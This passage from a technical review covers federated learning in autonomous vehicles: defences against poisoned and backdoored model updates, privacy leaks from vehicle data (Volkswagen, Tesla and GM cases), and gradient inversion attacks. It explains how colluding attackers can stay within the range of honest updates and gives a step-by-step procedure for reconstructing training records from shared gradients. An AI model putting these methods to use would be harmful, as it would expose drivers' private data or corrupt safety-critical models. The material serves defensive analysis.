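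FLAME groups the updates by direction, drops those outside the main group, clips the rest, and adds random noise to the average to reduce any remaining malicious influence.

### An honest car in the snow

Now suppose all five vehicles are honest, and the one that proposed 10 is the only one that has driven on snow. The five numbers are the same, so the trimmed mean is still 1.03 and the median is still 1.0. No calculation on these numbers alone can distinguish that vehicle from an attacker.

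If a parameter matters only on snow, 19 vehicles may propose a change of 0 while the one car driving on snow proposes 1. The average is then 0.05, while the trimmed mean and the median are both 0. Averaging lets the fleet slowly learn about snow, but it also lets the fleet learn a backdoor in the same way. The trimmed mean and median prevent both, however many rounds the fleet trains for.

Cars that have driven on snow can change the model only if they outnumber the attackers the server is set to tolerate. A server set to tolerate five attackers among 20 vehicles must trim the five highest and five lowest values, so at least six vehicles must have driven on snow to affect the model. Even with six, the change is 0.1 instead of the 0.3 that plain averaging would give.

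FLTrust has the same difficulty if the trusted recordings come from dry roads, because the snow car's update may point in a direction unrelated to the reference and get a weight near zero. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by recording snow with its own test cars, but this helps only with conditions it has thought of.

### Fourteen rules on a traffic-light task

*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compares 14 aggregation rules on pictures of traffic lights from the public LISA dataset. Mia and Amini divided the pictures unevenly among 20 simulated vehicles, five of them malicious, and trained a small network for 200 rounds. They tested each rule without an attack and against seven poisoning attacks. The table gives the final accuracy for seven of the rules.

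| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Scaling | Worst of the seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.74% | 99.65% | 51.30% | 51.30% |
| Krum | 98.38% | 98.61% | 98.64% | 84.31% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.45% | 99.67% | 99.44% | 98.26% |
| Median | 99.17% | 99.39% | 98.99% | 98.00% |
| FLTrust | 98.60% | 98.34% | 98.18% | 98.18% |
| FLAME | 99.41% | 99.52% | 99.44% | 99.05% |
| FoolsGold | 51.20% | 51.20% | 97.16% | 45.88% |

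Plain averaging failed under scaling but was hardly affected by label flipping, as the arithmetic for 20 vehicles suggests. Krum did worst against an attack designed to defeat it.

Three rules failed without any attack. FoolsGold and a similar rule, CONTRA, both scored 51.20%, and ShieldFL scored 81.44%. FoolsGold reduces the weight of vehicles whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that attackers act alike. When there are no attackers, it penalises only honest vehicles, which may be why it failed, although Mia and Amini do not investigate the cause.

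Three low scores, 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92%, keep recurring in the results, and they add up to exactly 100%. They are almost certainly the shares of the three light colours in the test pictures, so a model with one of these scores gives the same answer for every picture. The rarest colour, presumably yellow, makes up 2.92% of the test. A model that misread every yellow light and no others would still score 97.08%, and one that scored 99.41% could be misreading one yellow light in five.

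Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for the scaling attack, in which the malicious vehicles train on pictures with a trigger and then enlarge their updates. With FLAME, the model still read ordinary pictures correctly, with 99.44% accuracy, but Mia and Amini report only overall accuracy for this attack, so their results don't establish whether the trigger still worked.

The task is easy too. A small network that chooses among three colours can reach 99% accuracy with many different aggregation rules. A detector in a car also has to find the lights, and it can fail in more ways, such as missing one pedestrian in a crowded scene. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the better rules are weak evidence of which rule would protect such a detector.

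### Road conditions and the attacked class

A harder test uses models that classify the road surface from camera images so that a car can slow down before reaching water or ice. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, simulated 40 vehicles, 12 of them malicious, and selected eight to train in each of 60 rounds. The malicious vehicles only changed labels, marking a dangerous surface as a safe one, such as water as dry road. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, repeated the experiment with 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, and selected 20 per round.

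Overall accuracy showed little of the damage. In the 2026 study's largest task, with 27 types of surface, one network's overall accuracy under plain averaging fell only from 60.64% to 59.49%. But the network recognised only 42% of images of the attacked surface, down from 73%, and gave 30% of those images the attacker's label. Each surface counts for 1/27 of overall accuracy, so a loss of 31 points on one surface lowers overall accuracy by 31/27, or about 1.15 points, which matches the measured drop.

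The table gives the share of water images that one network, EfficientNet-B1, recognised correctly in the two studies.

| Rule | 40 vehicles, 12 malicious | 100 vehicles, 30 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Plain averaging | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| Krum | 41.9% | 4.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.8% | 46.5% |
| FLAME | 56.1% | 52.4% |
| FLARE | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| FedTrident | not tested | 84.4% |

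Krum did worse than plain averaging in most of the 2025 tests. In each round it changes the fleet's model using only one vehicle's update, so the model learns only about that vehicle's roads, and if the vehicle is malicious, no other updates dilute its effect. Malicious vehicles that flip the same labels may also send similar updates, which makes Krum more likely to choose one of them.

Label flipping did far more harm here than in the traffic-light test. Road surfaces are harder to tell apart than traffic lights, and 30% of the vehicles were malicious instead of 25%. Uneven data probably also contributed, because honest vehicles with few images of water cannot correct the model. In Liu and Papadimitratos's 2026 study, the attacked model misclassified 33% of water images as dry road with the default, uneven data split, and 18.5% when all vehicles had similar data.

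Random selection also weakened the defences. When 12 of 40 vehicles are malicious and a server draws eight at random, at least half of those drawn are malicious in 17% of rounds. A rule that relies on an honest majority cannot work properly in these rounds.

#### Errors of different severity

Mistaking ice for dry road is more dangerous than mistaking a wet road for a dry one, but ordinary accuracy counts each as one error. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore rank the surfaces by danger and weight each error by (e/2)^d, where e is about 2.718 and d is the number of places between the true and predicted surfaces. Calling a wet road dry is an error of one place and counts 1.36 times, while calling an icy road dry is an error of five places and counts 4.64 times. Their score is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the correct answers and the weighted errors. A model that gets 90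 of 100 images right scores 90/(90 + 13.6) = 87% if its ten errors are wet roads called dry, and 66% if they are icy roads called dry.

The weight depends only on distance, so calling a dry road icy counts as much as calling an icy road dry. The score therefore measures how far off the errors are, which is not quite the same as how dangerous they are.

#### Looking at the affected weights

FLARE, the defence in the 2025 study, examines the classifier's last layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class. If malicious vehicles relabel water as dry road, their updates and those from honest vehicles push the weights for these two classes in conflicting directions. FLARE finds the two classes whose weights changed most, compares the vehicles on those weights alone and drops the outliers. It permanently excludes a vehicle after repeated detections.

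FedTrident also checks how much the vehicles' updates differ in direction, and keeps a rating for each vehicle. The rating starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 when an update passes. The first time the server rejects an update, the rating falls by 0.15, and each further rejection in a row lowers it by 0.15 more than the one before. Three consecutive rejections lower it by 0.90 in total, which is enough to exclude a vehicle.

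When the server excludes a vehicle, it also subtracts that vehicle's past contributions from the model. If the vehicle's update raised a parameter by 1.0 in each of three rounds, and the server averaged the updates of 20 participants each time, it subtracts 3/20, or 0.15. This is an approximation, because the honest vehicles had meanwhile trained on the altered model, which changed their own updates.

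Each part of the defence helped. Using the ResNet-18 network, the model recognised 61% of water images with detection alone, 75% with exclusion added and 88% with the full method. Across six networks and three tasks, FedTrident recognised an average of 81.1% of the attacked surfaces, compared with 76.3% for plain averaging without any attack. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.1% against 80.3%. The defended model may therefore report the dangerous surface slightly too often.

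Some of the published numbers should be treated with caution. In the 2026 study, three of the four scores for plain averaging under attack are identical to two decimals for two networks on different tasks, which looks like a copying error. Another four scores match those in the 2025 study exactly, although the 2026 fleet was more than twice as large. In the 2025 study, one model reportedly gave 48.66% of water images the right label and 69.80% the label "dry", which is impossible if both figures refer to the same images. The table above therefore uses the share of images recognised correctly instead of the attack success rate.

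#### What happens to honest vehicles

Liu and Papadimitratos do not report how many honest vehicles their defences excluded. This matters more for FedTrident, which always divides the updates into two groups and discards the denser one. In 2025 they had chosen a different method for FLARE because some rounds contain no poisoned updates. Once FedTrident has excluded every malicious vehicle, the server still splits the honest ones into two groups and lowers the ratings of one. Taxis from one town could easily form the denser group.

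The ratings could exclude honest cars that have rare data. If an honest car has a 50% chance of rejection in each round and takes part in 12 rounds, the average in this experiment, it has a 58% chance of being rejected at least three times in a row, which would permanently remove it from the training.

### Driving policies on a simulated highway

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model that controls the acceleration of a car between two others on a highway, based on the gaps between the cars and their speeds and accelerations. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards and penalties for what the model does. They built the simulation from drone recordings of a highway near Baltimore. Ten simulated vehicles, two of them malicious, trained the model together.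 The researchers then measured the share of more than 50,000 test scenarios that had no collision.

Without an attack, all 12 aggregation rules reached 100%, compared with 89% for a vehicle that trained alone. Under attack, plain averaging fell to between 8% and 15%. Zhang and colleagues tried eight attacks in their main comparison, and each of the ten robust rules from earlier research fell below 15% in at least three of them. FLAME, for example, withstood five attacks and failed against three. Their own rule, SecApp, stayed at 100% under all eight.

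In SecApp, the server first looks for updates that lie within a set distance of more than half of all updates. From these it picks the one closest to their mean as the centre. It then accepts every update whose distance from the previous round's combined update is at most a set multiple of the centre's distance from that combined update.

If five vehicles send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 and the distance is 1, the first four pass the first step and the centre is 1.0. If the previous result was 1.2, the centre is 0.2 away. With a multiple of 10, the server accepts anything within 2.0 of 1.2, so it rejects the value 10 and averages the other four to get 1.0. The last step considers all vehicles again, so an honest car that sent 3.0 and failed the first step could still take part.

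SecApp wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 3.8% of honest updates, depending on the attack, and 2.5% when there was no attack. These rates are averages, so with ten honest vehicles, 2.5% could mean that each had one update in 40 rejected, or that one unusual vehicle had a quarter of its updates rejected and the others had none.

The perfect scores depend on the two settings. Zhang and colleagues tried five values for the multiple and four for the distance, and for each setting only the default gave 100% against all eight attacks. At a distance of 0.1, the server rejected so many honest updates that the score fell to 82% even without an attack. A carmaker facing an unknown attack could not tune the settings this way. A version that adjusts the multiple during training also scored 100%, but Zhang and colleagues tested it against only two attacks.

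Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far training with SecApp can end from a point where further small changes no longer help. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of rounds grows, while the other shrinks only if each vehicle gathers more experience per round. The proof requires that fewer than half of the vehicles are malicious and that each honest vehicle's gradient stays within a fixed distance of a common one. The second condition is harder for real fleets to meet, since a car that drives on ice may produce a very different gradient from the rest. The result also doesn't establish whether the final policy is safe.

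In the main comparison, every score was either 100% or below 15%, which suggests that the policy either learned to keep its distance or failed completely. This kind of test is good at revealing sabotage but would probably miss a policy that had become slightly more dangerous. In a separate test with three backdoor attacks, SecApp kept the attack success rate below 4%, compared with 82 to 90% for plain averaging.

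### Updates that pass the checks

The rules above are designed to catch updates that differ from the others. Several compromised vehicles can avoid them and still move the model by cooperating and staying within the range of honest updates. Suppose 15 honest vehicles send changes spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, with an average of 1.0, and five malicious ones all send 0.5. The mean falls to 0.875. The trimmed mean, with five values dropped from each end, falls to 0.82, and so does the median. Both do worse than plain averaging here, because trimming removes the five highest values, which are all honest, along with the five lowest.

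The more the honest vehicles' changes differ, the further attackers can move the mean while staying within the honest range. If the honest changes ranged only from 0.9 to 1.1, five vehicles at 0.9 would lower the mean to just 0.975.

One of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested follows this principle. Its malicious updates are no further from any honest update than the two most different honest ones are from each other. Of the 11 rules they compared with SecApp, only the median and the trimmed mean withstood it.

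An attacker can also hide a harmful update by sending it late. Honest updates can be late too, because a car may receive the model, train and then lose its connection for several rounds. If the shared parameter was 1.0 when the car received it, the car may return 1.1 when the rest of the fleet has already reached 1.5. Compared with the current model, this honest update looks like a change of −0.4. To learn from cars with poor coverage, the server has to tolerate such differences, and the attacker can benefit from the same tolerance. The server can record which version each car received and measure the change from there, which gives +0.1. But the car still started training from an outdated model, so its update may no longer fit the current one.

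Attackers can also target errors that appear only in the long predictions of world models, which use each predicted step as the input for the next. Suppose an update causes a 5-centimetre error in another car's predicted position, and the error grows by half with each step. After one step it is 7.5 centimetres, which would hardly show up in a test of short predictions. After ten steps it is 2.9 metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Liu and Papadimitratos point out that this kind of damage needs no trigger, since an update can make errors accumulate faster in dangerous scenes.

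### Testing what an update predicts

FedWM-Guard, a proposed defence for world models, evaluates updates by the predictions they produce. The server first checks signatures, rejects outdated or repeated messages, clips the updates and limits each vehicle's weight. It then applies each remaining update to a separate copy of the model and runs that copy through driving scenarios hidden from the vehicles.

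For each copy, the server measures four things: the error in short predictions, how far long predictions depart from a trusted reference, how often the predicted scene violates safety distances, and how much several models disagree. It combines these into a score V, with weights learned from examples of honest and poisoned updates, and rejects the update if V exceeds a threshold. The others receive a weight proportional to

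max(0, cos) × exp(−V/T)

where cos measures how closely the update's direction matches that of a trusted reference update, as in FLTrust, and T sets how strongly the score matters. With T = 1, an update with a score of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 3 and the same direction. Before the server adopts the combined model, it runs the hidden scenarios again, which is meant to catch groups of vehicles whose updates look harmless one by one.

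On the road, the car also stores its predictions, compares them with what its sensors later observe, and raises an alarm if the mismatch persists. If the risk remains high, a simpler controller that does not use the world model limits what the car may do. When several cars in a region raise the same alarm, the server verifies it and adds a similar situation to the hidden scenarios.

This could be fairer to cars with rare data. An update from a car on ice may look strange as a list of numbers but preserve or improve predictions in the hidden scenarios. However, the formula partly reduces this advantage. If the update's direction is unrelated to the trusted reference, cos is zero and the update gets no weight, however good the resulting predictions are.

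Backdoors are harder to detect, because the server would detect one only if a hidden scenario happened to contain the trigger or something close to it. The check on the road could reveal the error later, but only for actions the car took. If the model wrongly predicts that a lane change would be safe and the car stays in its lane, the sensors never record the outcome of that lane change. The server also needs to have access to each vehicle's update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

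Testing also takes a lot of computation. With 100 vehicles per round and 200 hidden scenarios, the server would have to run 20,000 long predictions before each averaging step, and 200 more to test the combined model.

FedWM-Guard is a design with no results yet. Liu and Papadimitratos plan to test it in the CARLA simulator, with vehicles that drive on different maps and in different weather, and with an attacker who knows the scoring formula. They intend to report how many attacks it detects when it wrongly rejects 1% or 5% of honest updates. If 1% of the fleet is compromised, a round of 100 vehicles would include one attacker on average. At the 1% rate, FedWM-Guard would then reject about one honest car for every attacker it catches. At 5%, it would reject about five, probably including the cars with the rarest data.

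## What vehicle data reveal about people

Genuine recordings also carry a risk, because they contain information about the driver, the passengers and the people a car passes. What a stranger can learn from them depends on the sensor and on what the stranger already knows, such as who owns the car.

### Faces, number plates and streets

Road-facing cameras record faces and number plates. Anyone with access to a vehicle register can look up the name registered to a plate, and face-recognition software can identify a face if it has a reference photograph. Cabin cameras show whether the driver is drowsy, holding a phone or travelling with someone.

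Blurring faces and number plates in driving video removes the most direct clues to identity but leaves the street visible. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 people with windscreen-mounted recorders. They blurred faces and plates in the video and removed GPS coordinates from the data they released. They then tested whether software could recognise drivers who were not in its training data, giving it five minutes of each person's driving as a reference and using other trips as the test. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates two recordings of the same driver as more alike than two recordings of different drivers, which is 0.5 for guessing.

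Software that used only the forward video scored 0.937, but the score fell to 0.675 when the researchers compared only recordings with the same vehicle model, speed range and type of traffic situation. The video features also predicted the route 347 times as well as guessing. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the software recognised places more than driving behaviour. That makes it a poor measure of driving style, but a person's usual streets can also identify them, and blurring faces does not hide the streets.

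### Places and people in lidar scans

A lidar scan records the shape of a street. Cars already match this shape to a detailed map to find their position, so anyone with a similar map could try to work out where a recording was made, even after its satellite positions have been removed. *ConcreTizer* (Kim, Hwang et al., 2025) cites earlier work on extracting location from point clouds, and on recognising faces, people and activities, but does not measure how well these methods work on recordings from traffic. Faces seem the least likely to be recognisable, because at 20 metres only about two beams in each row fall across a face. Body size and gait are more plausible clues to identity.

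Some systems send other computers a neural network's intermediate features instead of the 3D points from the sensor. An earlier study tried to restore the scene from these features, failed, and concluded that nobody could. Its method predicted coordinates for every small cube of space, and because the software stores empty cubes as zeros, most of the restored points clustered around the origin.

Kim and colleagues' method predicts whether each cube of space is empty, then places a point at the centre of each occupied cube. With cubes 10 centimetres wide, that point is at most 9 centimetres from the true point. The method restored scenes from KITTI and Waymo recordings. The attacker needs a copy of the network that computed the features, but can use public recordings to train the software that reverses the network.

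### Home, work and habits from positions

A car's position trace can reveal personal details with little analysis. The place where the car is parked at three in the morning on most nights is usually its owner's home, and the place where it is parked on weekday mornings is often a workplace.

In December 2024 the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad had left location data from electric cars open to outsiders. Flüpke and Kreil count 893 million positions from 807,357 cars, about 1,100 per car, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, the club's presentation of the case. The coordinates had six decimal places for 468,721 cars and only one for the other 338,636. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the sixth decimal place marks a distance of about 11 centimetres, fine enough to identify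 a parking space, and the first a distance of about 11 kilometres, which identifies roughly a town.

The presenters could tell from the precise positions where a person lived, worked, shopped, played tennis and took children to school. They could also see who visited a brothel, a newspaper office or an embassy, and who worked for Germany's intelligence services. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that such data could also link a driver to prisons and addiction clinics. The journalists checked the data against that of two politicians, among others.

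The exposed records also included more than 600,000 customer entries with names and email addresses, some with home addresses and phone numbers. According to heise online, Cariad responded that it had never merged the data in a way that allowed conclusions about individuals, and that it had no sign that anyone except the club had accessed the data. Even if Cariad never merged the data this way, an intruder might have been able to.

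### Who is driving

Pedal and steering signals can help identify who was driving a car, which the owner's name does not settle. Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou (2025), in *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus*, describe a 2016 study that told 15 drivers apart, two at a time, with 100% accuracy. All of them had driven the same car on the same route. *Driver Identification via the Steering Wheel* (2019) adds that 90 minutes of data from the brake pedal alone were enough for the same result. A study of 276 drivers reached 76.8% accuracy.

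Carmakers' secrecy about their CAN identifiers does little to protect drivers' privacy. In *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs* (2019), Remeli, Lestyán and colleagues identified drivers from a group of 33 with 75 to 85% accuracy without decoding the messages.

Many of the near-perfect scores depend on how researchers divide their data. If they cut each drive into short windows and assign these at random to training and testing, windows from the same few minutes end up in both. The software can then recognise the drive by that day's traffic or engine temperature. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TEMPEST*, using their own model on two datasets.

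| Drivers | Random windows | Last fifth of the same drive | A drive left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 truck drivers, one drive each | 99.99% | 91.2% | Not possible |
| 10 drivers, four drives each | 99.99% | 79 to 94% | 41 to 66% |

Random guessing would be right 2.2% of the time with 45 drivers and 10% with ten, so the signals do help identify the same driver across different drives. The 91.2% result is harder to interpret because each person drove only once, so differences between drivers can't be separated from differences between days. The truck study's system also used heart rate from a wristband, which cars do not normally record.

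Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on everyday driving because their test always used different trips. From vehicle signals without video, their software identified the right driver 44% of the time, about 33 times as often as guessing. Its AUROC was 0.935, falling to 0.811 when the driving conditions matched. The signals contained no coordinates but still predicted the route 197 times as well as guessing, probably because every road has its own sequence of bends and stops.

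Wang and colleagues' driver-matching software made false matches and missed true ones at the same rate, 12.7%, when the two kinds of error were balanced. At that rate, the software would wrongly flag about 127,000 people in a search for one driver among a million others. In a family of four who share a car, it would wrongly flag about 0.4 people on average. Such software is therefore much better suited to identifying which family member was driving than to finding a stranger in a city.

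Driving signals may also reveal personal traits. Kidmose and colleagues describe a UK study of 19 drivers in which the men's speed and engine torque varied more than the women's, though the sample is too small to show that this holds generally. They list detecting impaired driving among the possible uses of their own recordings, and an insurer or employer could learn about a driver's alcohol use or illness this way.

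### What Tesla's staff saw

Some people see vehicle data as part of their work. Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of employees shared customers' camera recordings in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023) reports that the recordings included a naked man walking towards a car and a crash in which a Tesla hit a child on a bicycle. Tesla employed hundreds of people to label such images. Some of them had to identify objects inside customers' garages because cars on Autopilot were having trouble backing out.

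Tesla told customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording came from. The reporters could not obtain any of the images or determine how widespread the sharing was. Some former staff said the only sharing they had seen was for legitimate work purposes. Tesla did not answer detailed questions.

### What General Motors sold

From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a programme it advertised as a way to drive more safely. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM sold data on these drivers to brokers, who resold the data to insurers, and some drivers paid higher premiums as a result. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the insurers could see when each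 drive began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated hard, and whether they broke the speed limit.

The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office estimates that GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales. The states count nearly 10.3 million affected drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. GM therefore earned about $2 per driver, and the October 2026 settlement costs it about $21 per driver.

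GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them. Smalley reports that the states alleged GM later removed these customers from the programme without telling them and left their data with the brokers and insurers. GM says it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and has strengthened its privacy practices. A separate suit by Texas continues.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any data about an identifiable person, which can include a position trace without a name. A carmaker needs a legal basis for each purpose and may collect only what that purpose requires. It can ask an owner for consent to train on recordings, but it cannot ask every passer-by, so for them it usually has to show a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. In the Volkswagen case, Flüpke and Kreil also point to Article 32, which requires adequate security,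 and Article 9, which restricts the use of data that reveal health, sex life, religion or political opinions, all of which a car's parking location can suggest.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GM of misleading its customers. Its final order, dated 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026), bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions such as emergencies. The consent requirement would cover collecting data for training, but the order binds only GM.

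California's privacy law limits how much personal data companies may use. The state's attorney general first enforced that limit in a $12.75 million settlement with GM, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026).

China's 2021 rules on automobile data security encourage companies to process data inside the car and to leave collection off by default. If a company cannot obtain consent from people outside the car, it must anonymise their images, for instance by blurring faces, before the images leave the vehicle. Companies must store in China any road video that shows faces or number plates, and may export it only after a security assessment.

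### What federated learning would have prevented

Federated learning protects data that would otherwise leave the car only to train a model, but little of the data in these cases left for that reason alone. The table includes the Subaru flaw that Wu and colleagues describe.

| Case | Why the data left the car | Would federated learning have kept them there? |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | To improve batteries and software | Partly: models of battery behaviour could train in the car, but customer accounts and fault reports would still leave it |
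| Tesla | So that people could label images | No, unless software in the car had supplied the labels |
| General Motors | For sale to data brokers | No |
| Subaru | To run a connected-car service | No |

Volkswagen could have prevented most of the harm more simply by shortening the coordinates, and Flüpke and Kreil list its failure to do so among the company's mistakes. A battery model needs temperatures and charging records, but not the parking space. The same data also show why manufacturers will go on collecting from individual cars. They included 45 vehicles that may have caught fire, and engineers who want to know why need the history of each of those cars, not a fleet average. Crash investigators likewise need the record of the car that crashed.

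The FTC noted in its reply to public comments that GM drivers can still send their driving data directly to an insurer in return for a discount.

Even so, there are strong reasons to keep training data in the vehicle. Someone who breaks into one car's storage obtains one household's movements, whereas Cariad's store held those of 800,000 cars. The GM case shows that a company can stop collecting data and still be unable, or unwilling, to retrieve what it has passed on. For these reasons, Chellapandi and colleagues rate central collection lowest for privacy, federated learning with a server higher, and training in each vehicle alone highest.

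Whoever controls a car can still access the data that stay in it. The Dutch data protection authority investigated Sentry Mode, which films the surroundings of a parked Tesla, and found that owners could view images of people who did not know the car had filmed them. It held the owners, not Tesla, legally responsible for these recordings. *On the Road to Risk*, by the US privacy group EPIC, warns that connected cars put people who face domestic violence at particular risk. Federated learning does not protect them from a partner who has the key to the car or the password to its app.

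## What can be recovered from shared model updates

Anyone who receives a car's model update can try to reconstruct the recordings the car trained on. How much they can recover depends on how long the car trained before sending the update, on the model, and on whether the server is honest.

### Matching a gradient

Gradient inversion is a search for an input that would have produced the gradient the car sent. The server knows the model because it supplied it. An attacker with access to the server proceeds in four steps:

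1. Fill an image of the right size with random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient that the model produces for this image.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the one from the car.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and return to step 2.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write this as finding the x that minimises

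D(∇L(x, y), g) + λ·R(x)

Here g is the gradient from the car, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient for the guessed image x with label y, and D is the distance between the two gradients. R penalises images that don't look like photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ is the weight of this penalty.

Attackers usually work out the label first. In the last layer of a typical classifier, each class has a gradient equal to its predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. For example, if the model gives "car" a probability of 0.5, "cyclist" 0.3 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the gradients are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, then the image showed a cyclist, because only the "cyclist" gradient is negative.

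### Reading a record off exactly

With a one-layer model and a single record, the attacker doesn't need to search. Suppose the model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from a car's speed x₁ and steering angle x₂, and the loss is half the squared difference between z and the target. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, and the gradient for b is the error alone. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

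x₁ = (gradient for w₁) / (gradient for b)

For example, take a speed of 20 metres a second, a steering angle of 3 degrees, weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and b = 1. The model's output is 4.5. If the target is 4, the error is 0.5, and the gradients are 10 and 1.5 for the weights and 0.5 for b. Dividing the weights' gradients by b's gradient gives 20 and 3, exactly what the car recorded. If the car sends its changed parameters instead of the gradient, the learning rate multiplies all three numbers and cancels out in the division.

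This method fails when the gradients are averaged over several records. If a second record has a speed of 10, an angle of −1 and an error of 1.5, the average gradients are 12.5, 0 and 1. The division then gives a car driving straight ahead at 12.5 metres a second, which looks plausible but matches neither record.

### What makes real updates harder to invert

Because cars usually take many training steps between rounds, the server sees the sum of many gradients, each computed on a slightly different model. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, measured how this affects the reconstruction of batches of four pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 images. They compared the reconstructions with the originals using LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical ones. For a standard attack,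 the score rose from 0.02 after one local step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Du and colleagues treat a picture above 0.1 as unrecognisable. They tested at most ten steps, whereas a car that trains three times on 2,000 images in batches of 16 takes 375.

Larger batches and higher-resolution images give an attacker more unknown values to recover. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one different batch produces exactly the same gradient. YOLOv8x has 68 million parameters, so a batch of eleven full-resolution colour frames from the MUSES camera passes this limit, as does a batch of 56 images shrunk to 640 × 640 pixels. In practice, attacks fail well before the limit. In Du and colleagues' tests, reconstruction worked well only for images below 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30.

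Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and resolution. The total error over a batch would grow at that rate even if every pixel stayed equally accurate, so the bound alone doesn't show that individual pictures get worse. It also assumes a smooth, convex optimization problem, which isn't the case for a deep network. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether individual pictures get worse.

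Shared updates leak less about the training images once the model is well trained, partly because different images then produce more similar gradients. When Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 training rounds, the attacks worked only in the early rounds.

### A server that alters the model

Besides observing updates, a malicious server can change the model it sends, for instance so that a particular neuron responds to only one record in the batch. Dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient then recovers the record, regardless of batch size.

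Guo and colleagues find these attacks effective but easy to detect, and recommend that clients check each model before training on it. In a vehicle fleet, the manufacturer normally writes both the server's software and the car's, so it could get a customer's images by changing the car's software to upload them. The more likely attackers are therefore an intruder on the server and an employee with access to stored updates. To guard against an intruder, cars could accept only models signed with a key kept off the server. They could also compare a short fingerprint of the model with other cars, which would reveal if one car had been sent a different version. Deleting each update after averaging would limit what an intruder could find, but FedTrident needs the old updates to subtract an excluded vehicle's contributions.

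### The dispute over practical risk

Du and colleagues concluded in their review, presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) had already argued that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk, because ordinary federated training uses enough images and local steps to defeat the attacks.

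At the same conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, blaming the failures on poor searching. Earlier attacks stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while adding strong noise to the true image moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The attacks had therefore stopped before solving the problem, rather than finding a false solution that fitted the gradient. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values and adjusts its steps to avoid overshooting.

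In one experiment, 100 simulated clients each had 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue. Each client trained on its images once, in batches of 16, which takes about 12 steps. Three volunteers then judged whether each reconstructed image showed the same content as the original. They judged that 20.4% did, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack that had more information about the clients' data.

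In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues present a newer attack that matches first the direction of the gradient and then its size. The table compares the two attacks by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels. At 20 decibels, the typical error per pixel is about 10% of the range of pixel values, and at 10 decibels it is about 32%.

| Attack and images (224 × 224 pixels) | Images per batch | Local steps | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
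|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, tissue | 16 | 1 | 18.4 | 12% |
| Fan and colleagues, tissue | 16 | 12 | 13.6 | 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues, faces | 1 | 1 | 21.6 | 8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, faces | 1 | 2 | 15.0 | 18% |
| Zhu and colleagues, faces | 8 | 2 | 12.5 | 24% |

With a second local step, the new attack lost most of its advantage, reaching 15.0 decibels for a single face, about the same as an older method. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest where devices train on little data per round. When they ran FedLeak in their own set-up, it reached only 11 to 14 decibels, even with one image and one step. They used a different network with random starting weights, so their result does not refute those of Fan and colleagues, but it shows how much an attack's performance depends on the set-up.

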